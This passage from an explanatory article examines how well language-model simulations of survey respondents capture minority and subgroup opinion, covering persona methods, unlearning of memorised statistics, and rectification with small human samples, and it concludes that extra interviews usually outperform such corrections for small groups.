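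None of these tests covered combinations of traits. Suppose again that 10% of a population is Black, 50% is Republican and 1% is both. Even if all Black Republicans changed their answer to a question, the figure for Black adults would move by at most 10 points and the figure for Republicans by at most 2. A model trained on those two figures learns very little about Black Republicans.

### Errors inherited from the survey

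Even when every group has the same number of training examples, the examples for small groups are less reliable. In a survey of 5,000 people, a group that makes up 0.7% of the population has about 35 respondents. If 3% of that group in the population holds an opinion, there is a 34% chance that none of the 35 respondents does. The training target for that answer is then zero, so the loss, which normally penalizes the model for dropping rare answers, doesn't penalize it for dropping this one.

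Random errors like this can partly cancel out over thousands of questions, as long as the model learns general patterns and doesn't memorise individual results. But Pew surveys a panel, so many of the same people answer multiple surveys. If the few Muslims on the panel happen to be unusually well educated, the error will tend to go in the same direction on many questions.

Systematic non-response is a more serious problem for sensitive attitudes. If 60% of a group distrusts the government, and these people are half as likely as the others to take part in a survey, the survey will show 43% distrust. Weighting by demographic traits may not correct this, because people with the same traits can differ in their willingness to answer.

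A model trained on the survey would learn the 43% figure, and it would tend to score better on new questions from the same survey if it repeated the bias. The General Social Survey is a better test because it recruits a separate sample, but people who distrust the government may avoid both surveys.

### Keeping one person's answers together

The models trained by Suh, Cao and their colleagues predict each question separately, so answers drawn from their estimates lose the connections between a person's opinions. If the same half of a group distrusts both the courts and the police, only about a quarter of the simulated people will distrust both.

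In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) train two models. The first learns to predict the share of people who choose each answer. The second learns from complete questionnaires to predict each answer from a person's background and previous answers, and it then writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. A program reweights the pooled questionnaires until the shares match the first model's predictions. This reweighting is the same as raking, except that it matches predicted shares instead of known population totals.

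The researchers tested the method on questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and on a survey of teachers. One measure was Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who score high on one question also score high on related ones. On European values questions that were absent from training, the simulated alpha was off by an average of 0.363 when Qwen3.5 9B answered each question separately, and by 0.078 with the combined method. Both methods were equally accurate on the answer shares for individual questions. With only 1,000 training respondents instead of 28,268, the combined method had an error in alpha of just 0.066, but its answer shares were less accurate.

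The added structure therefore resembles that of real answers, although its errors are still larger than the differences between two human samples. The method barely improved estimates of how opinion differs between groups. When the researchers changed a persona's education, age, place of residence or a combination of traits, the simulated change in opinion was off by an average of 0.164 points on the answer scale, compared with 0.169 for the model that answered the questions separately. They report no results for ethnic or religious minorities. Because the method only reweights generated questionnaires, it also can't restore a combination of opinions that appears in none of them.

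### Personas with stable differences

Fine-tuning on complete questionnaires requires individual people's answers. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tried to restore variety without such data in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They first examined ordinary demographic personas on three US surveys. Compared with real people's answers, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation, and opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated.

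Raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid party stereotypes or adding a life story can weaken these correlations and make the sample look more varied, but largely by making each persona's answers more random rather than by giving the personas different views. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they moved to the other side of the scale 8.1% of the time. With these remedies, people simulated by Qwen3.8 27B did so 15% to 18% of the time.

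Bang and colleagues instead use a program to randomly assign each persona lasting individual traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and positions on particular issues relative to the persona's own party. One persona, a strong Democrat, is "noticeably more conservative" than similar people on taxes but more liberal on regulating banks. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party more often, as political scientists have found among voters.

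The researchers then apply the equivalent of a low temperature, so that each persona answers consistently. This would normally make the answers within a group too similar, but these personas already differ from one another. Finally, they adjust the answers to match published survey percentages for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

On Qwen, these personas switched sides 7.4% of the time, close to the human figure. When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human consistency, the new personas had the lowest error in the correlations between answers in all six combinations of model and survey. In one combination, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. But on Gemma 4, the personas switched sides only 0.4% of the time, and on GPT-6.1 Sol, ordinary demographic personas had a lower correlation error after the same adjustment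 to party percentages.

The simulated sample has the right spread of opinion within each party because the researchers took that spread from a human survey. The connections between opinions are more realistic than before, but the simulation can't be used to identify who disagrees with their party, because a program assigned the disagreements at random. The program also ignored race and religion when assigning them, and the researchers didn't test whether the results were accurate for racial or religious minorities.

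Much of the variety may also come from the researchers' assumptions rather than from the model. On Qwen, shifting the answer probabilities directly by the same random amounts, without describing them in the persona, reduced the correlation error from 2.51 to 1.74. Having the model read the descriptions reduced it only slightly more, to 1.65. On Gemma, the direct shifts barely helped, so the model contributed much more.

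### Removing memorised statistics

Some of the uniformity in simulated answers may come from memorised data. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), a research digest, describes a test of this by Dalloul and Pfeifer, *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (2026). They asked five models what inflation people expected. The average answers were within a percentage point of those in real surveys, but 44% to 70% of real respondents gave answers more than 3 points away from the most common one, and almost no simulated respondents did. Dalloul and Pfeifer attribute this to the models having memorised official inflation figures and published survey averages.

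They tried to remove this knowledge from Llama 3 by unlearning, which is training that makes a model less likely to give chosen information in its answers. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, so the model gets worse at predicting the memorised text instead of better. The other, negative preference optimisation, trains the model to treat the memorised answers as undesirable.

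Both methods greatly increased the spread of answers, perhaps too much. The digest lists "tail accuracy" as 0% before unlearning and 97% and 98% after it, compared with 44% for humans. The human figure suggests that this measures the share of answers more than 3 points from the most common one. If so, after unlearning, the simulated answers were more than twice as likely as real ones to fall that far from the most common answer.

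A similar spread also didn't mean similar behaviour. In a simulated experiment on how people revise their expectations after getting new information, the gradient-ascent model partly reproduced the human reactions, while the other model did not. Unlearning is hard to extend to most minority opinions because it can remove a published average that crowds out other answers, but it adds no information about what members of a particular group think.

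## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a model's answers using human answers as the reference, without changing the model itself as fine-tuning and unlearning do. If those human answers come from past questions, the researcher learns a rule from them and applies it to the new question. If a small sample of people has answered the new question itself, the researcher can use rectification, which estimates the model's average error on those people and subtracts it.

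### Rules learned from past questions

The simplest correction maps simulated answers onto human ones. Bang and colleagues used such a map to match their personas' answers to party percentages. It orders both sets of answers from lowest to highest and moves simulated answers along the scale until the percentages agree. Suppose 10% of simulated people have no trust in an institution, 40% have a little and 50% have some, while the human figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. The map moves a quarter of the "a little" answers down to "none" and a fifth of the "some" answers down to "a little". The result matches the human percentages by construction, so the map cannot estimate percentages that nobody has measured. A map fitted separately for each party also does not account for race within a party.

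*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weights digital twins so that their weighted answers match the human percentages on past questions, then applies the same weights to their answers to a new question. Unlike importance weights, which depend on who the simulated people are, these weights depend on how they answer. The method reduced the distance from the human answers by 46% to 57% on film ratings and a set of opinion questions.

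Fan and colleagues also add an imaginary respondent for each option, who chooses that option every time. This can restore an answer that no twin gives. But each imaginary respondent has the same weight on every question. If the one who always picks "no trust at all" gets 5% of the weight, the estimate for that answer is at least 5% for every institution, even one that hardly anybody distrusts completely.

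When individual people's past answers are available, Fan and colleagues use the twins to learn how answers to the old questions predict the answer to the new one, then apply that relationship to the real people's old answers. In one set of fine-tuned twins, this raised the correlation with real answers from 0.058 to 0.299. The twins predicted individuals badly but were still useful for learning how answers to different questions are related. The method assumes that these relationships are the same among people and twins, so it could give wrong answers for a minority group whose opinions are related differently.

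Learned weights can work for particular groups if an earlier survey has results for them. In *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), subgroup weights learned on one survey wave had an error of 0.0129 when applied to another, nearly the same as the 0.0127 for weights fitted to the second wave. A model fine-tuned on subgroups' survey answers had an error of 0.0249.

### How rectification works

Rectification needs a large simulated sample of N people and a small sample of n real people who have answered the question. The model also answers as each of the real people. If y is a person's real answer and f is the model's answer for that person, then

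estimate = average of f over the N simulated people + average of (y − f) over the n real people.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Suppose 50% of the simulated respondents distrust the courts. Among the people interviewed, 60% distrust the courts, but the model predicts 52% for those same people. Adding this 8-point difference to the simulated 50% gives an estimate of 58%. The estimate is lower than the 60% from the interviews because the model's answers suggest that the people interviewed are slightly more distrustful than the population.

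The estimate is unbiased if the real people are a random sample of the target population and the simulated people have the same mix of traits as that population. The first average has an expected value of E(f), and the second has an expected value of E(y) − E(f). These expected values add up to E(y), the true figure, however wrong the model is.

The model's quality affects the estimate's precision. With separate samples of simulated and real people,

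variance of the estimate = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

Simulated respondents cost little to generate, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The mean of the human sample alone has a variance of Var(y)/n, so rectification helps only if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) shows that this requires the covariance between the real and simulated answers to exceed half the variance of the simulated answers.

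An inaccurate model can therefore still improve the estimate. If its answer for everyone is exactly 10 points too high, a single interview is enough to correct it. A model that gives everyone the same answer doesn't help, even if that answer matches the true average, because it contains no information about how one sample differs from another. The rectified estimate is then just the human average. Several models gave everyone the same answer about trust in political parties in the Chilean survey.

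A tuned version of the method limits the damage from a poor model:

estimate = average of y over the real people + λ × (average of f over the simulated people − average of f over the real people).

At λ = 1 this is the original formula, and at λ = 0 it leaves out the simulated answers. The best λ is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), limited to the range from 0 to 1. When Cov(y, f)/Var(f) falls within that range, the remaining variance is Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. As Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, n interviews then give about the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) interviews without the model.

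| Correlation with real answers | Value of 25 interviews | Value of 1,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 25.1 | 1,005 |
| 0.20 | 26.0 | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 33.3 | 1,333 |

The first correlation is Qwen's within-country correlation for trust in European institutions, and the second is close to the average for the digital twins in the study of 164 outcomes.

### A group with 25 interviews

Suppose a survey includes 25 randomly chosen members of a minority group in which 70% distrust an institution. The variance of their answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so an estimate from the human sample alone has a standard error of √(0.21/25), or about 9.2 percentage points.

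Now suppose the model's answers for this group are split evenly and unrelated to the real ones. Their variance is 0.25, and the variance of the difference between real and simulated answers is 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46. Rectification without tuning removes the model's 20-point bias on average, but its standard error is √(0.46/25), or about 13.6 points, which is larger than the standard error from the 25 people alone.

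The best λ here is zero, which leaves the human estimate unchanged. But the researcher has to estimate λ from the same 25 people. With so few people, the correlation between an unrelated model's answers and the real ones typically differs from zero by about 0.2, so the model will often get some weight by chance. Wei and Zhu warn that very small samples and subgroups can make corrections unstable and the usual confidence intervals unreliable.

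Rare answers are even harder to correct. If the model never gives an answer, the corrected estimate of that answer's share is just its share in the human sample, and a sample of 25 may easily include nobody who chose it.

### Gains on real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested rectification on three survey questions, with 100 human answers for each. One, from a US diet survey, measured how many calories people had consumed in a day. The other two, from Pew, asked whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions. The simulations used GPT-4o mini and three small open models. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true average and the gain or loss in effective sample size compared with using the 100 human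 answers alone.

| Simulation | Error, uncorrected | Error, tuned correction | Gain, tuned | Gain, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% | −32% |
| Personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% | −36% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | −37% |
| Fine-tuned on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% | −43% |

Correction removed most of the error, but mainly because it relied on the human answers. The average λ, the weight given to the simulated answers, was 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for the question about parents and 0.05 for the one about the Supreme Court. When the simulation used personas based on earlier answers, 100 interviews combined with simulated answers were as informative as about 107 interviews alone on average, and 114 at best. Without tuning λ, they were only as informative as 57 to 68 interviews alone.

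Wei and Zhu tested rectification on a much larger set of questions: 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 questions from a national health survey. They based the simulated sample on census data for more than 3 million people. The best language models increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health. For the General Social Survey's 3,544 respondents, the increase equals about 100 extra interviews. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey waves did better, with gains of 7.5% and 12.2%. The gains were usually smaller for differences between groups, such as the gap between White and non-White respondents after adjusting for age, sex and education.

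Language models have an advantage on new questions, for which no earlier answers exist. GPT-5 mini's answers on self-rated health correlated at 0.44 with people's, about as high as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers. Health is easier to predict from demographic traits than most opinions are, so the advantage would probably be smaller for a new question about trust.

### Dividing human answers between training and correction

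A researcher with a fixed number of human answers can use some to fine-tune the model and the rest to correct it. Using the same answers for both would make the correction too small, because a model predicts the people in its training data better than it predicts others. Cross-fitting avoids this by training several versions of the model, each on part of the sample, and correcting each version with the answers of the people left out of its training.

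Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of splitting 1,000 human answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. Giving more to fine-tuning improved precision further but added bias, and the gains in precision were uncertain. They recommend keeping most human answers for correction unless the goal is a model that can answer follow-up questions. They tested these splits only on the diet survey, so the best split may be different for opinions.

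### One correction for everyone

A correction estimated on the whole population can fix the national figure while leaving the group figures wrong. In the two-group example used for reweighting, true distrust was 40% in group A and 70% in group B, the model estimated 42% and 50%, and the weighted national estimate was 2.4 points too low. Adding 2.4 points to everyone's estimate gives the correct national figure of 46%, but it moves group A to 44.4%, further from the truth, and raises group B only to 52.4%. Group B's estimate is still 17.6 points too low, which is about the typical error from interviewing seven randomly chosen members of the group.

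A single correction works only if the model makes about the same error for every group. Tigre and Souto give real and simulated ratings of the Democratic Party from the 2016 American National Election Studies, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also shows the effect of shifting each model's ratings by its average error across the three groups.

| Respondents | Human | GPT-4 | GPT-4 minus 12 | Falcon-40B | Falcon-40B plus 6 |
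|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73.4 | 84.2 | 72.2 | 55.1 | 61.1 |
| Independents | 42.2 | 56.6 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 45.3 |
| Republicans | 21.7 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 30.7 |

GPT-4 rated the party too highly by a similar amount for all three groups, so lowering its estimates by a single amount would bring each one within 3 points of the human answers. Falcon-40B, an open model, gave estimates that were much too low for Democrats and slightly too high for Republicans. Raising both by the same amount would improve the estimate for Democrats but triple the error for Republicans. A researcher can't tell which case applies without human answers from each group.

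Krsteski and colleagues tested a single correction on seven groups in the diet survey, starting from a fine-tuned model. The error fell from 5.8% to 3.5% for Black respondents and from 7.8% to 4.8% for Mexican Americans, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The paper's introduction mentions correcting estimates for subpopulations to within 5%, but three of the seven groups had larger errors after the correction. These results provide little evidence about opinion in small groups, because the smallest group had 717 members and the researchers did not repeat the test on the opinion questions.

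### Allocating interviews across questions

Ye and Yoganarasimhan use rectification to plan a survey before it starts. They call the variance that remains after the best correction a question's rectification difficulty, written A. To minimise the total squared error, the number of interviews for each question should be proportional to

√(importance × A / cost per interview).

A question with a difficulty of 0.24 should get twice as many interviews as an equally important and costly question with a difficulty of 0.06. The difficulty of a new question is unknown, so the researchers predict it from the question's wording, using past surveys that have both human and simulated answers.

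They tested this on digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and on simulated respondents to the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. Squared error fell by 11.4% and 10.5%, respectively, compared with using no model and giving every question the same number of interviews. Correction alone reduced it by only 3.6% and 1.5%, and the rest came from moving interviews between questions. The best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of the 133 in the second. On divisive subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, the model often gave the same answer for nearly every respondent.

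Since correction reduced the variance so little, much of the gain may come from interviewing more people about questions they disagree on, which pollsters could do without a language model. The reported gains are also for all respondents together, so they don't show whether estimates for minority groups improved.

The same rule can allocate interviews across groups, and the result depends heavily on which estimates matter to the researcher. In the earlier two-group example, suppose there are 1,000 interviews and the model's answers don't improve the estimates at all. If only the national figure matters, group B should get about 190 interviews, slightly less than its share of the population. If the two groups' estimates matter equally, it should get about 480.

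### People who don't respond

Rectification corrects the model towards the people who answered the survey. In the earlier example, where distrustful people were less likely to respond, the survey found 43% distrust instead of the true 60%, and a rectified estimate would also be 43%.

Tigre and Souto combine rectification with weights for non-response. Their estimator needs a list of everyone invited to the survey, including those who didn't answer. For each person it calculates

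m + (r/π) × (y − m),

and then averages the results. Here m is the answer predicted by a statistical model, which can use the language model's answer as one of its inputs. The value of r is 1 if the person responded and 0 otherwise, and π is the estimated probability that the person would respond. If people like a certain respondent answer only half the time, the prediction error for that respondent counts twice, to make up for a similar person who didn't answer.

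The estimate is approximately right if either the predicted answers or the response probabilities are right. In simulations where at least one was right, the average bias was below 0.03 units. But when only the predicted answers were right, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 88% to 94% of the time.

The researchers also hid some of the human answers in real surveys that had been complete. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on respondents' recorded traits, the average bias in ratings of the two parties was at most 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. When it depended on the answer itself, the bias was 5.3 points for the Democratic Party and 5.7 for the Republican Party, and almost none of the confidence intervals contained the true value. The estimator therefore can't correct for distrustful people avoiding surveys unless their recorded traits explain why they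 do so. These tests measured averages for whole samples. An estimate for one group would need the same assumptions to hold within that group, and anyone using the estimator would have to check them separately.

### The Korean persona panel

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested correction directly on groups. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a South Korean model, each answer as about 8,000 personas to eight questions about whether people used services such as generative AI, streaming and social networks. A simulated panel cost about $25 with Gemini.

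The researchers compared the simulated answers with a national survey in 14 groups defined by sex and age. The average error was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Using the national average for every group gave a smaller error, 11.6 points. They then used some of the survey's respondents to learn how each model's error varied, usually as a curve across age groups, and tested the correction on the remaining respondents.

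The table compares this method with two others that use the same respondents but no language model. The first uses each group's average. The second, shrinkage, moves that average towards the level predicted from age and sex, and moves it further when the group has few respondents. All figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Real respondents used | Corrected Gemini | Corrected EXAONE | Group averages | Shrinkage |
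|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| 250 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 430 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 860 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 2,598 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

With 2,598 respondents, correction reduced the models' errors by about 70%, but the respondents' answers alone were more accurate than the corrected simulation. The corrected simulation was more accurate only when the sample was small. Much of that advantage came from sharing information between groups, which shrinkage does without a language model. The corrected simulation's largest advantage over shrinkage was 2.3 points, with about six respondents per group.

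Kim and Cho also estimated the answers of groups from which they had used no respondents. After correction, the errors were 6.2 points for Gemini and 5.7 for EXAONE, compared with 8.6 for a prediction based on the other groups' real answers. But when they left out teenagers, whose real and simulated ages didn't match, only EXAONE still had a lower error than that prediction.

The correction also became outdated quickly. When Kim and Cho applied the 2024 correction to 2025, the errors were 12.0 and 13.1 points. Reusing the 2024 survey results unchanged gave an error of 6.7 points. Age and sex groups are easier to correct than most minorities, because neighbouring age groups tend to resemble one another. The study tested service use rather than trust or other sensitive opinions.

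### When to interview more people instead

Rectification with a random sample can be relied on to give an estimate for a whole population that is about as unbiased as the survey itself and usually slightly more precise. For a small group, this is true only if the correction comes from the group's own members, and the benefit is then tiny. A 4% gain is equivalent to 40 extra interviews in a survey of 1,000 people, but only one in a group of 25.

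To reduce the standard error for the 25-person group from 9.2 points to 5, a pollster would need 84 interviews, 59 more than the current 25. To reach the same precision without the extra interviews, the model's answers would need a correlation of about 0.84 with the group members' answers, far above the 0.07 and 0.20 in the earlier table. If the group's opinion matters to the study, the extra interviews are the better use of money.

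If those interviews are impossible, applying a correction estimated from other groups may be better than using the raw simulation. This is most defensible when the model's errors follow a pattern the researcher can check, as they did with age in Korea. It is much riskier for people such as Black Republicans, because the model's errors for Black adults and for Republicans may be a poor guide to its error for people who are both.

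Interviews also provide the answers of people who disagree with their group. Rectification changes only the estimated percentage. Krsteski and colleagues point out that the simulated answers remain biased.
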